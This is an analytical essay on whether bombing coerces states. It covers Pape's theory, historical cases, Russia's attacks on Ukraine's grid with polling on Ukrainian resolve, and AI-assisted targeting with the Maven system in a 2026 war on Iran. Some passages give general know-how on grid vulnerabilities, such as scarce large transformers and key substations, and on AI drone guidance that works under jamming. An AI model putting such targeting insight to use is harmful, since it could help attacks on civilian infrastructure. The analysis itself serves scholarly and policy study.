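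Governments and citizens also doubt that surrender will stop the pain, which is the assurance problem that Pauly describes. In 1945, more than two-thirds of Japanese expected enslavement, starvation or annihilation if they lost. In Spain, the Republicans had lost all hope of British or French help by the end of 1938, and their front was failing. Partly because their supporters feared Franco's reprisals, they still didn't surrender until their army had fallen apart. Pape lists this as a failure of his own theory, which predicted that denial would work.

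Saddam Hussein had the same worry in February 1991. When the Soviet envoy Yevgeny Primakov urged him to leave Kuwait, he asked whether his retreating soldiers would be "shot in the back". He accepted a Soviet plan for withdrawal on 21 February, but the United States also wanted the Iraqis to leave their heavy equipment behind, and he refused. When his troops retreated after the ground war began, American aircraft destroyed whole columns of them on the road to Basra.

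### Rotterdam, May 1940

The raid on Rotterdam on 14 May killed about 850 people, and the Dutch commander surrendered that day with most of his army intact. A member of the Dutch General Staff later explained why the German threat to Utrecht was so powerful by asking readers to imagine such an attack on other crowded Dutch towns. His account is direct evidence that fear for civilians weighed on the decision to surrender.

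The rival explanation is that the Netherlands had already lost. Dutch strategy depended on blowing up the bridges over the Rhine, but German paratroopers seized several and held them until heavy ground forces arrived. Pape quotes the foreign minister's summary of the situation on 14 May, which was that the Allies had to either send adequate help at once or let the Dutch commanders act as they judged best. Churchill told him that Britain could not send enough.

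Both explanations are probably true. Military defeat was near, and the bombing persuaded the commander not to wait for it. But the bombing didn't break the Dutch state's will to stay in the war. The queen and her ministers had left for London the day before and kept fighting from there with their navy and colonial forces.

### Japan, August 1945

Japan surrendered with about two million soldiers still under arms in the home islands, so its surrender passes the strict test of coercion. Historians disagree about whether the firebombing, the blockade, the atomic bombs or the Soviet attack mattered most.

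The fire raids began in March 1945 and eventually hit 64 cities, burning an average of 43 percent of each. Emperor Hirohito toured the ruins of Tokyo that month, but Japan fought on for five more months. There were no mass protests, and ministers gave the army all the available fuel and much of the dwindling food. To see what changed the leaders' minds, Pape traced how three groups moved along a four-step scale: no surrender, limited surrender, flexible surrender and immediate surrender.

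| Event in 1945 | Civilian leaders | Emperor | Army leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massive fire raids, March | None | None | None |
| Americans invade Okinawa, April | Limited | None | None |
| Okinawa falls, June | Flexible | Flexible | Limited |
| Hiroshima, 6 August | Immediate (some of them) | Immediate | Limited |
| Soviet attack, 9 August | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate, at the emperor's request |

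Japan's leaders changed position seven times. Pape links two of the changes to the atomic bomb, none to conventional bombing, and the rest to military setbacks. But the timing alone can't prove that Okinawa moved the civilian leaders and the fire raids did not, because cities were burning throughout these months and those leaders first shifted only weeks after the raids began. An article from the University of Exeter treats the firebombing, the food crisis and fear of communism as more important than the atomic bombs.

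The American bombing survey judged that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry or any plan to invade. No document can confirm this, because the bombs were dropped and the Soviet Union did enter the war. Major Simon Mace, a US Air Force intelligence officer, also credits punishment in *Pape's Denial in the Nuclear Age and the Russia-Ukraine Context* (2022), pointing to the firebombing, the mines that American aircraft laid in Japanese ports, and the atomic bombs. The mines and the blockade caused terrible shortages among civilians, but they also cut off fuel and metal that the armed forces needed, so they were at least as much denial as punishment.

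The main dispute is over the last few days before Japan's surrender. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa complains in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* (2007) that Americans have argued mostly about why their leaders dropped the bombs and have neglected how the bombs affected decisions in Tokyo. He told the military newspaper Stars and Stripes that the Soviet declaration of war was "the greater shock". Japanese leaders had hoped that Moscow would mediate a peace, and Hasegawa points out in an article for the History News Network that on 7 August, the day after Hiroshima, the foreign minister was still telling his ambassador in Moscow to find out the Soviet answer. The Supreme War Council, the inner cabinet that ran the war, did not meet in response to Hiroshima but met within hours of the Soviet invasion. Some army leaders doubted that the bomb was atomic, but none claimed that the Soviet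 attack was unimportant.

The emperor's own words are evidence for the other side. In his broadcast to the nation on 15 August, Hirohito spoke of "a new and most cruel bomb" and did not mention the Soviet Union. Two days later, he told his armed forces about the Soviet attack and left out the bomb. These statements mainly show that he gave each audience a reason it could accept. The National WWII Museum in New Orleans therefore gives weight to a private letter to his son, in which he blamed Japan's weakness in science and its underestimation of Britain and America, and again did not mention the Soviet Union.

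The museum also cites a postwar interview with the prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, who said that the atomic bomb had removed the Americans' need to invade. Japan's remaining plan was to kill so many invaders on the beaches that Washington would offer better terms. That plan was useless without an invasion. On Suzuki's account, the bomb worked partly as denial, because it took away the army's last hope of success as well as threatening more cities.

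Hasegawa accepts that the bomb and the Soviet attack had a cumulative effect, which seems the best-supported reading. On that reading, suffering citizens probably did not force the surrender. The emperor and a handful of officials made the decision, and some army officers attempted a coup to stop them. The Allies' terms also mattered. Japan first asked to keep the throne, and the Americans promised nothing but replied that the emperor would be subject to the Allied commander, which implied that he would remain.

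### Hanoi, December 1972

For eleven days from 18 December 1972, American B-52s and other aircraft dropped about 20,000 tons of bombs on and around Hanoi and Haiphong. A month after the raids stopped, North Vietnam signed the Paris peace accords. Many Americans concluded that the "Christmas bombing" had terrified Hanoi into making peace.

The order of events makes that unlikely. Hanoi had already accepted the main terms in October, after American aircraft had helped stop its invasion of the South. The deal collapsed because South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, demanded 69 changes. Hanoi then began to stall, and Pape thinks Thieu's refusal had made Washington look like an unreliable negotiator. The agreement signed in January differed from the October draft in about twelve places, mostly in wording, and still let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South. The bombing may have brought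 Hanoi back to terms it had already accepted, but it won almost no new concessions.

Historians who doubt that the raids affected Hanoi at all argue that President Nixon was really trying to reassure Thieu. Sir Robert Thompson, a British counterinsurgency expert, thought instead that Hanoi would by then have accepted any terms. Pape rejects both views and argues that the raids wrecked Hanoi's attempts to rebuild its railways and depots, reminding its leaders that another conventional invasion would fail. He quotes Tran Van Tra, the North's commander in the South, as evidence that the troops there were too exhausted to fight. But nine months of ground combat would explain their exhaustion at least as well as eleven days of raids on the North.

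The evidence that the raids worked by terrorizing civilians is weak. By North Vietnam's count, the raids killed 1,318 people in Hanoi and 305 in Haiphong. Crews had orders not to bomb unless they were certain of the aim point. The US Air Force's own study reported a drop in morale but no sign that the leadership was losing control.

### Serbia, 1999

NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days in the spring of 1999 to make its leader, Slobodan Milosevic, withdraw his forces from the province of Kosovo, where they were driving out the Albanian majority. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms on 3 June without fighting NATO ground forces. Pape calls this "the one case" in a century in which punishing civilians may have had a coercive effect.

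Venable and Lukasik (2021) argue for strategic bombing in *‘Bombing to Win’ at 25*. Strikes on Serbian forces in Kosovo did little to stop the expulsions, which sped up after the bombing started. Milosevic moved towards a settlement only after NATO turned to targets deep inside Serbia. Many Serbs believed that NATO was hitting civilians on purpose, and Venable and Lukasik argue that this helped convince Milosevic that NATO was able and willing to destroy the country's infrastructure. They add that diplomatic and economic pressure played a part. Milosevic also faced some pressure from below in May, when families of reservists protested in several southern Serbian towns and some soldiers left Kosovo to join them.

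Pape thinks Milosevic was more afraid of an invasion than of the bombing. The bombs had killed about 500 Serbian civilians, few by historical standards, and NATO was hitting fewer new strategic targets towards the end. It had also widened the supply roads in Albania and put more than 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders. Pape relies mainly on the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin, who said after meeting Milosevic on 8 June that NATO had a plan for a ground operation if the peace deal fell through. But Milosevic had accepted the terms five days earlier, so the remark is better evidence of why he might have kept to the deal than of why he accepted it.

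Milosevic had also lost the support of Russia, his most important ally, whose envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin helped bring him NATO's terms. Those terms were easier to accept than the ones he had rejected before the war, which would have let NATO troops move freely throughout Yugoslavia. The June terms let them enter only Kosovo, under United Nations authority, and left him in office. These changes all came within a few weeks, so their timing can't show which one was decisive. Serbia remains the best candidate for a success by conventional punishment, but factors other than the bombing contributed a lot.

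### What Pape's critics add

Several critics say Pape's categories are too rigid to describe real campaigns. Venable and Lukasik note that the December 1972 raids mostly hit military targets and frightened civilians only as a side effect, and that killing a general is both decapitation and denial. They also report objections from two airpower theorists. John Warden, a retired US Air Force colonel, argued that many wars are about more than territory, so beating an army in the field may not resolve what the war is about, though Pape had said only that territory is usually the main issue. Barry Watts thought Pape left too little room for chance and confusion. By 2022 Pape had extended his theory, arguing that killing leaders can wear down a militant group with little local support, as it did al-Qaeda, but rarely works against groups with deep local roots.

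Mace objects that if Germany's total defeat counts as a failure of punishment, it must also count as a failure of denial. Pape would agree. He also calls a surrender shortly before defeat only a minor success, so denial may work better than punishment and still save the attacker very little fighting.

The most important criticism of Pape's argument is that punishment and denial can work together. Venable and Lukasik report that the political scientists Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman argued after Kosovo that Pape had failed to credit strategic bombing for reinforcing other kinds of pressure. *The Politics of Coercion* (Hinman, 2002) concludes that no single theory is enough for short, limited wars and proposes a three-phase campaign that combines the theories.

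Pape's formula shows how the combination could work. Take the invented starting point used earlier, with B at 100, p(B) at 0.6, C at 50 and p(C) at 0.8, so that resisting is worth 20:

- If denial lowers p(B) to 0.45, R = 45 − 40 = 5, and the target resists.
- If punishment raises C to 70, R = 60 − 56 = 4, and the target resists.
- If the attacker does both, R = 45 − 56 = −11, and the target concedes.
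- If the punishment also makes people angrier, so that B rises to 130, R = 58.5 − 56 = 2.5, and the target holds out after all.

Pape's theory gives civilian suffering a role only after the military outlook has darkened. Suffering that a government could bear while victory looked possible can be enough to make it surrender once hope has gone. His critics' strongest point is that the outlook may not need to be hopeless first. The danger in their approach is that nobody can reliably predict how angry a population will become.

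Pape accepts that punishment can work when the target cares little about the issue and the attacker cares more and is stronger. He expects such cases to be rare, because an attacker with little at stake is easily put off. The bombing of Serbia doesn't quite fit that expectation. Kosovo was not vital to most NATO members, but they bombed for 78 days, partly because the risk to their own forces was very low.

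### When punishment has come closest to working

Several conditions recur across the disputed successes, though no case had all of them. A campaign that relied on AI would have to create these conditions or find another way to succeed.

- The target's military prospects were already poor. The Dutch had lost the river crossings, and Japan could no longer supply its forces.
- It had nobody left to turn to. Britain couldn't save the Dutch, Moscow attacked Japan when Tokyo was hoping for its mediation, and Russia helped deliver NATO's terms to Serbia.
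- The attacker could plausibly do something much worse, quickly, before people could adapt. The threat to Utrecht had this quality, and the atomic bombs had it most of all.
- The demand was clear, and the target could expect the attacks to stop if it complied. Hanoi knew exactly which agreement it had to sign.
- Rulers could concede and survive. Hirohito kept his throne, Milosevic kept his office for another year, and Hanoi kept its troops in the South.
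- The stake mattered less to the target than its own survival did. This was truest of small colonial disputes, such as the fine that British aircraft helped to collect in Aden.
- A few people could decide quickly, without waiting for pressure from the streets. A general surrendered in the Netherlands, an emperor intervened in Japan, and Milosevic dominated the decision in Serbia. In none of the four cases did the public force its government to give in.

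## Does hitting power grids precisely work better than bombing cities?

People's ability to adapt and their anger at the attacker defeated the bombers, and attacking a power grid might avoid both. A modern city needs electricity for water, sewage, heating, trains and phones, and that electricity passes through fairly few places. An attacker with accurate weapons could leave millions of people cold and in the dark within days while killing few of them directly. People can't move a grid as quickly as they can leave a city, and fewer deaths might mean less hatred. The Air Corps Tactical School had much the same idea about New York in 1939, but the bombers of the time often missed, whereas today's missiles and drones can hit a single substation.

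Power stations generate electricity, transformers beside them raise its voltage for long-distance travel, and substations near the users lower it again. Large transformers are tempting targets because manufacturers build them to order, so replacing one can take many months. Electricity is also hard to store in bulk, so an attack affects users at once. Countries differ in how concentrated their supply is. In *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems*, Thomas Griffith (1994) estimated that some countries might lose 75 percent of their supply if they lost 25 power stations, while China would lose only a quarter if it lost its 100 biggest.

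### When American aircraft turned off the lights

Griffith, a US Air Force officer, found that air planners had given four reasons for attacking electricity: to lower civilian morale, to put pressure on political leaders, to hamper the armed forces and to slow war production. He concluded that only the last was sound, and only in a long war against a country that makes its own weapons.

American aircraft destroyed about 90 percent of North Korea's generating capacity and almost as much of North Vietnam's, but Griffith found little sign that either campaign changed the enemy's policy. In December 1972, raids cut North Vietnam's working capacity from 115,000 kilowatts to 29,000, and laser-guided bombs put a Hanoi power station out of action for six months. Factories stopped and homes went dark, but government offices and the army had portable generators, and foreign allies could replace lost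 production.

Neither country had depended much on electricity. Griffith quotes a journalist who noticed that people in wartime Hanoi had lived with candles and oil lamps for years, and he warned American planners not to assume that everyone would miss electricity as much as Americans would. So these cases can't show how a fully electrified society would react.

Iraq in 1991 was more dependent on electricity. Its power stations could generate 9,500 megawatts, almost twice the country's peak demand. American aircraft flew 215 sorties against the system, about 1 percent of their total, and cut its capacity to less than 300 megawatts. The planners mainly wanted to paralyse Saddam Hussein's command, though they also hoped to affect the public's mood. Griffith saw some of the results himself after the Iraqis shot him down on 19 January and held him in Baghdad for six weeks. Most of the places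 they held him had no power, but the underground military intelligence building where they interrogated him never lost it.

Civilians had no such protection. Hospitals lost power, water plants stopped purifying, and sewage got into the water supply. Griffith cites William Arkin of Greenpeace, who estimated that 70,000 people died as a result, and Beth Osborne Daponte of the US Census Bureau, who estimated that 100,000 Iraqis died of disease after the war. He thought such numbers far too high, partly because 70,000 deaths would give Iraq a death rate almost twenty times Japan's from dysentery and typhoid in 1944. But the Allies had not attacked Japan's grid, so that comparison can't show the effect of losing one. Griffith also seems to have used Japan's rate for only one of the two diseases, and adding his figures for both makes the ratio about eleven.

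Whatever the true toll, much of it came too late to influence Saddam's decisions about Kuwait. A coercer also can't easily stop this kind of harm, because clean water doesn't return as soon as the bombing ends. That weakens the promise of relief that Schelling thought coercion depended on.

### Yemen and the politics of precision

Griffith advised the United States not to attack national grids, partly because civilian deaths would turn opinion at home and abroad against it. Marius Bales and Max Mutschler argue in *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point* that autocrats feel much less of this pressure, since they don't have to fear free elections, independent courts or a free press. Such rulers can use accurate weapons to make a whole society suffer, with political consequences they can tolerate.

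Bales and Mutschler's main case is Yemen, where a coalition led by Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates fought the Houthi movement. Between 2015 and 2022 the coalition launched more than 25,000 air raids. More than a third hit civilian sites, and researchers couldn't identify the target in another 39 percent. The coalition bombed farms, fishing boats, markets, hospitals, roads and water plants, but only in areas the Houthis controlled. Bales and Mutschler conclude that it was trying to make those areas unliveable, so people would leave and the Houthis would lose recruits. Destroying such scattered targets with unguided bombs would have wasted aircraft and munitions.

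The geographical pattern supports their reading of the coalition's intentions, but they offer no evidence that the pressure worked. When a truce began in April 2022, the Houthis still held the capital and governed most of the population. The 1991 war also fits their theory poorly, since the United States shut down almost an entire national grid when its democratic institutions were healthy. NATO, whose members were mostly democracies, also attacked Serbia's electricity supply in 1999.

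### Ukraine, winter by winter

Ukraine is a much better test. It has cold winters, almost everyone depends on the grid, and pollsters have repeatedly asked Ukrainians whether they would give in. Russia began its systematic attacks in October 2022, after Ukrainian troops recaptured most of Kharkiv region. Its aims are partly military. 虎嗅网's *战火中遭受重创的乌克兰能源设施及其教训* (2026), an account on a Chinese business news site, lists its aims as hampering arms production, drawing resources away from the army, and creating enough hardship to force negotiations.

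In the first winter, Russia mainly attacked high-voltage substations. Ukrenergo, the national grid operator, counted roughly 1,200 missiles and drones aimed at energy sites. According to 虎嗅网, outages affected 30 to 40 percent of the country at their peak, and Kyiv lost power for four to eight hours a day. Repair crews worked around the clock, often installing mobile transformers as a temporary fix.

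The following winter was fairly quiet until March 2024, when Russia turned to power stations. That spring Ukraine lost more than 9 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity, about half of what it needs on a cold winter day. In late August Russia sent more than 200 missiles and drones in a single attack, according to the International Energy Agency's *Ukraine's Energy Security and the Coming Winter* (2024). The agency warned that supply in the winter of 2024–25 might fall 6 GW short of a peak demand of 18.5 GW.

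The winter of 2025–26 was the worst so far. Ukraine went into it with an estimated 17.6 GW back in service and came out with less than 10 GW, according to *Ukraine's Energy System Survived Winter, but the Political Risks Are Still Ahead*, which cites the energy minister for the second figure. Léry Moffat (2026) reports in *Russia's attacks push Ukraine's energy system to the brink* that Russia launched 4,442 drones and 135 missiles in January alone, most of them at energy infrastructure, during the coldest January in over a decade. Russia had previously tried to collapse the national grid, but Green Deal Ukraina, a Ukrainian energy think tank, found that it now concentrated on big cities and the plants that heat them.

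According to 虎嗅网, demand that January was about 18 GW and the system could supply about 11 GW. If everyone had shared the shortage equally, each user would have lost power for a little over nine hours a day. But hospitals, water pumps and some factories had priority, so many households probably lost power for longer.

Ukraine avoided a lasting national collapse for several reasons. Nine reactors at the three nuclear plants it still controls can supply about 7.5 GW, and it can import up to 2 GW from the European Union. Engineers have repeatedly repaired some plants and protected others with sandbags, netting and concrete shelters. The IEA says these barriers and air defence together stopped some attacks, but it also warned that Russia kept adapting and sending more weapons. In spring, people used less electricity and solar panels produced more, and the shortage fell to about 1 GW between attacks.

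The campaign was intensifying again in late 2026. *Russia keeps striking Ukraine's energy system* (Helme, 2026) reports that Ukraine had finished only 47 percent of its planned winter protection by 1 September. Russia began using faster, jet-powered drones and attacked bridges in Kyiv. By early November, experts quoted in NV's *Why autumn Russian strikes are already cutting power* (2026) said that Russia had destroyed all the generating capacity inside the capital, so damage to the substations supplying the city could stop the metro and the water supply. In October Donald Trump announced an "energy ceasefire". President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Russia attacked energy sites 76 times in the following week (Hürriyet Daily News, *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter*). An attack on Dnipropetrovsk region in November left 600,000 people without power, according to RFE/RL's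 *Russian Strikes On Energy Targets Leave 600,000 Ukrainians Without Electricity*.

### What Ukrainians said they would give up

Since May 2022 the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) has asked Ukrainians by phone whether they would accept some loss of territory to get peace quickly and keep their independence. In January 2026 it also began asking whether Ukraine should exchange the part of the eastern Donbas region it still holds for American and European security guarantees. The last three rows of the table show answers to this second question, so they don't continue the earlier series.

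| When | Ready to accept | Opposed | Attacks on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | 8–10% | 82–87% | First winter campaign, from October |
| December 2023 | 19% | 74% | Fairly few |
| February 2024 | 26% | 65% | Fairly few |
| May 2024 | 32% | 55% | More than 9 GW lost that spring |
| October 2024 | 32% | 58% | Heavy attacks since August |
| February 2025 | 39% | 50% | Third winter campaign |
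| May–June 2025 | 38% | 52% | Between heating seasons |
| Autumn 2025 | 38% | 54% | Gas and heating plants under attack |
| November–December 2025 | 33% | 53% | Fourth winter campaign |
| *Donbas question:* January 2026 | 40% | 52% | About 7 GW short |
| October 2026 | 35% | 61% | Blackouts in Kyiv before winter |
| November–December 2026 | 33% | 61% | Fifth winter campaign |

About a tenth of Ukrainians were willing to give up land throughout the first winter of blackouts. That share more than tripled between May 2023 and May 2024, but most of the rise came before Russia started destroying power stations in March 2024. Re: Russia (2024), a research project on Russia and the war, links the rise to the failure of Ukraine's summer offensive in 2023. The dates fit that explanation well, but the US Congress was also holding up a large package of military aid for part of this period, so the figures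 can't separate disappointment over the offensive from worry about allies.

The cause of the rise from 32 to 39 percent between October 2024 and February 2025 is less clear. Ukrainians were living through another winter of attacks, and blackouts may well have contributed. But Russian troops were also advancing in the east, and Trump had returned to the White House and opened talks with Moscow.

Willingness to accept territorial losses did not rise further during the grid's worst winter. Interfax-Ukraine's *Most Ukrainians oppose territorial concessions in war with Russia* puts it at 38 percent in autumn 2025. By December it had fallen to 33 percent, according to Pohorilov's *Most Ukrainians reject territorial concessions, 39% back freezing the front line* (2026). Outright opposition barely changed, so most of the people who were no longer willing had become undecided. Opposition to giving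 up Donbas then rose by nine points during 2026. In January, 31 percent of people in Kyiv were in favour of giving up Donbas, compared with 40 percent nationally, according to Novinite's *52% of Ukrainians Reject Giving Up Donbas, 40% Open to Concessions* (2026).

### Tired, but not ready to accept Russia's terms

KIIS asked the most direct question in August and September 2026: whether Ukraine should fight on if Russia tried to cut off power, heating and sewage that winter, or accept any Russian demand, even one that amounted to defeat. Anton Grushetskyi (2026), in *Ukraine's actions in the event of Russian attempts*, reports that 77 percent chose to fight on and 12 percent would accept any demand. Support for fighting on was highest in Kyiv, at 83 percent, and even most people who distrusted Zelensky chose it. The question offered only surrender as the alternative, which probably raised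 support for fighting on. Respondents were also predicting their reaction to hardship still to come.

Answers to a milder question, whether people would endure the war for as long as necessary, have changed more. In January 2026, 65 percent of Ukrainians said they would. The share in Kyiv rose from 61 to 69 percent between April and the summer, while Russia was hitting the city with ballistic missiles. Grushetskyi thinks the attacks made people more convinced that Russia threatened their existence. In September the national figure was 62 percent, almost unchanged since late July, but the share who were certain of victory fell from 60 to 47 percent over the same weeks (Doluda, 2026, *Despite intensified Russian attacks, 62% of Ukrainians ready to endure war*).

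Resolve then fell too. In the survey that ended on 2 December, 55 percent were ready to endure as long as necessary, down from 62 or 63 percent in October. Most of the change was towards "don't know". Grushetskyi (2026), in *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace*, attributes the fall partly to the attacks, the cold and the power cuts. Kyiv's figures support that explanation. The share ready to endure there fell from 76 to 63 percent, and the share undecided tripled to 22 percent, according to h.ua's *Готовність терпіти війну знизилася до 55%* (2026). A national sample of 1,026 probably includes only about a hundred people from Kyiv, so the size of the drop there is uncertain. The share ready to endure rose in the east.

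This is the best evidence so far that the campaign is wearing people down. But the share willing to hand over Donbas did not grow between October and December. Russia has caused a great deal of harm and some weariness, though very few of the weary have accepted the terms on offer.

### Guarantees matter more than blackouts

Fear of losing American support didn't make more Ukrainians want to concede. Mukhina (2026), in *Most Ukrainians reject giving Russia all of Donbas*, describes readiness to endure as rising in October, after Washington eased sanctions on Russia and cut the intelligence it gave Ukraine. But the September survey had already found 62 percent ready to endure, so readiness may have held steady.

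What allies promise after a settlement matters a great deal. In late 2026 KIIS read each respondent one of three versions of the Donbas deal:

- If Ukraine had to withdraw first and would then get only limited American guarantees, 19 percent accepted and 75 percent refused.
- With unspecified guarantees in exchange, 33 percent accepted and 61 percent refused.
- If Western troops were deployed first, with a duty to repel another attack, 42 percent accepted and 51 percent refused.

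Only 320 to 355 people heard each version, so each figure could be off by about seven points. Even so, the gap between 19 and 42 percent is larger than any change KIIS has recorded on the Donbas question in 2026. As in Pauly's assurance dilemma, Ukrainians who might give up land want to know that the war would end. Russia's attacks after the announced energy truce gave them a reason to doubt it, and 80 percent told KIIS they didn't expect the American-led talks to bring lasting peace.

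Some polls have found majorities for compromise. In October 2026 the firm Active Group found 51.7 percent prepared to consider a territorial compromise, according to The Moscow Times' *Половина украинцев заявила социологам о готовности уступить территории ради мира* (2026). 24 Канал's *Большинство украинцев готовы пойти на территориальные уступки в обмен на мир* (2026) reports that a poll by the firm Rating in the same month found that most people would give up some land in return for Western guarantees. That March, KIIS itself found 61 percent support for a deal that also included EU membership by 2027 and money for reconstruction, according to bne IntelliNews' *Majority of Ukrainians back peace deal with territorial concessions if framed positively* (2026). These polls show that many Ukrainians would trade land for safety, but they don't show support for Russia's terms or whether the power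 cuts created that willingness.

KIIS also can't survey the occupied regions and doesn't include Ukrainians who went abroad after the invasion. Many sceptics have left, which would make the remaining public look more united, though survey experiments suggest that respondents' wartime caution distorts their answers only a little, according to Russia Matters, a Harvard research project. In January 2026 Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and about two million men were wanted for avoiding the draft. Those numbers probably reflect fear of the front far more than cold flats, but they show that many people who want the country to hold out would rather not do the fighting.

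*A grim reality and a brighter future*, an analysis by the Polish state think tank OSW, attributes Ukrainian endurance mainly to fear of occupation. People who expect occupation to be worse than a winter without heating won't concede to get the heating back. Ralph Peters, in the Hoover Institution's *Does Attacking Civilian Infrastructure Weaken Or Strengthen A Hostile Regime And Population?* (2026), warns against drawing universal answers from historical cases. A country with less at stake might well give in to the same attacks.

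### What AI adds to the strikes

Very little of the damage to Ukraine's grid required AI. Substations don't move, and anyone with a satellite map can find them. By the 1980s, American cruise missiles could compare a camera image with a stored picture of the target area. The basic form of the Geran-2, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136 drone, uses satellite and inertial navigation to fly to coordinates that the launch crew enters beforehand.

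AI is more useful when jamming blocks the satellite signal. A drone with a camera and a small onboard computer can find its position by comparing the ground below with stored images. In the last seconds of flight, it can also recognise the shape of a transformer and steer towards it. This precision matters because a drone carries a small warhead, which may do little lasting damage if it explodes in the yard beside a transformer. Ukrainian officials reported in 2025 that some Russian long-range drones contained Nvidia Jetson computers, which suit this kind of image processing, and Ukraine has fitted machine vision to drones it sends against Russian refineries. But Russia also uses jam-resistant antennas and video links to human operators, so nobody outside its forces can say what share of the hits were due to AI.

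Software can also plan the attack. Russia sends drones along winding routes to avoid gun crews and times some of them to arrive with missiles. A learning system could improve those routes after each night's losses, though there is little public evidence of how far Russia has automated this planning. AI could also model a grid to find the few substations whose loss would cut off the most people. That would address Griffith's complaint that American planners knew how much electricity their enemies produced but not what would happen without it. He also complained that planners assumed the enemy would not adapt. Ukrainian engineers can adapt by running the same models to decide which transformers to shelter first.

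The huge number of drones is due more to mass production than to algorithms. Russia launched about 33 drones for every missile in January 2026. A Geran costs tens of thousands of dollars by most estimates, while a cruise missile can cost a million or more, so Russia can afford to lose most of its drones on the way. Defenders are also looking for cheap ways to shoot them down. In October 2026 Ukraine's air force said that new automatic gun turrets had shot down jet-powered drones for the first time.

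Better guidance and planning would let Russia black out more homes with fewer weapons, and might let it destroy equipment faster than Ukraine can repair it. If that left Ukraine unable to run its railways or make its own drones, the attacks would work as denial, by limiting its ability to fight, whatever the public felt. As punishment, meant to make the public give in, they would still leave Ukrainians facing the same Russian terms, with no more reason than before to trust that the attacks would stop.

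## Did AI-assisted bombing break Iran's resolve in 2026?

AI had a much larger part in the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 than in Russia's strikes on Ukraine's substations, which Russia hardly needed AI to find. American forces used the Maven Smart System, an AI-assisted targeting program, and struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The opening strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials and commanders. In December, more than nine months later, the Islamic Republic still governs Iran and rejects Washington's terms.

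In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, John Arquilla, a long-time American defence analyst, reports that Air Force generals and other Pentagon officials have told him they hope AI will fix strategic bombing's poor record. He thinks the Iran war has already proved them wrong.

### How Maven proposes a target

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on it until 2018, then withdrew after protests, and the software company Palantir stepped in. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes two main innovations: algorithms that recognise objects in images, and a single screen that brings all the data together. In outline, a target passes through these steps:

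1. Maven takes in drone video, satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted signals and written reports. Arquilla counts nine major sensor systems, and the software also draws on databases of older intelligence.
2. Algorithms trained on vast amounts of imagery mark objects that look like enemy fighters or vehicles.
3. The software matches reports that seem to concern the same object, puts it on a map and tracks it. It can also run a pattern-of-life analysis, which means working out the routine of a person or place from repeated observation.
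4. An operator looks through the candidates and nominates some as targets. The software can suggest which aircraft or missile to use.
5. Intelligence officers check the identification, planners estimate the danger to civilians, lawyers advise, and a commander approves or rejects the strike.
6. Analysts compare images from before and after the strike to decide whether to attack again.

People decide at two points, when an operator nominates a target and when a commander approves it. Their decisions depend heavily on what the screen shows them. For buildings, much of that information comes from databases that analysts compiled before the war, so a target that has just appeared may rest on a judgement made years earlier.

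### How long did anyone look?

The American count of targets had passed 13,000 by 9 April, just after the most intense phase of the bombing ended. Arquilla puts the average for the opening weeks at around 500 a day and calculates that this left just under three minutes for each target. The table repeats his calculation for other daily rates.

| Pace | Targets a day | Time per target, if people review one at a time |
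|---|---|---|
| First day | 1,000 | 1.4 minutes |
| Arquilla's average for the opening weeks | 500 | 2.9 minutes |
| Average over 39 days of bombing | about 330 | 4.3 minutes |
| The US Air Force's goal of 1,000 an hour | 24,000 | 3.6 seconds |

These figures don't measure how long anyone spent on a target. Several teams work at once, so ten teams sharing 500 targets would have almost half an hour for each. Planners had also chosen many of the fixed sites long before the war, when they had time to check them.

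Giving each of the first day's 1,000 targets an hour of one trained person's attention would take 84 people on twelve-hour shifts, which a force of that size could easily find. Real checks need several specialists, but the force could find even five times as many people. At 1,000 targets an hour, the same review would take 2,000 people. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has reported that about 20 people using Maven can match the output of a targeting staff of some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. A commander can use the staff this frees to check targets more carefully or to strike more of them. Arquilla believes the Air Force's obsession with speed determined that choice.

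### Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed about 150 people, 120 of them children. The school is next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. According to Arquilla, the targeting data dated from before the school opened a decade ago, and nobody checked it against recent satellite images.

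It is still unclear who or what made the mistake. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and stressed that a human makes the final decision.

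If the data was out of date, the missile probably hit its intended target, and a more accurate missile would have killed the same children. A pattern-of-life analysis might have saved them, because hundreds of children arriving every morning are easy to spot. But a hurried staff has little reason to request that analysis for a site the database already lists as military.

A faster campaign can also hit more wrong targets even if its error rate falls. In a hypothetical example, a staff without AI strikes 150 targets a day and misidentifies 2 percent of them, resulting in three wrong strikes. If AI halves the error rate but raises the pace to 500 targets a day, there are five wrong strikes.

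Arquilla reports that air strikes hit nearly two dozen more schools and ten hospitals in the following weeks. Together with Minab, that is about 35 sites, or roughly 0.3 percent of 13,000 targets. The true share of wrong strikes could be much higher, because this count leaves out homes and other buildings, or lower, because strikes on something nearby may have damaged some of the schools and hospitals. By the standards of the Second World War, the bombing was very accurate.

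### Did Maven spare civilians in Somalia?

Shabibi studied an earlier war, in Somalia, where the Maven software reached the American base at Baledogle in December 2017, years earlier than outsiders had known. Shabibi concludes that civilian harm from American strikes there rose after Maven arrived, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it.

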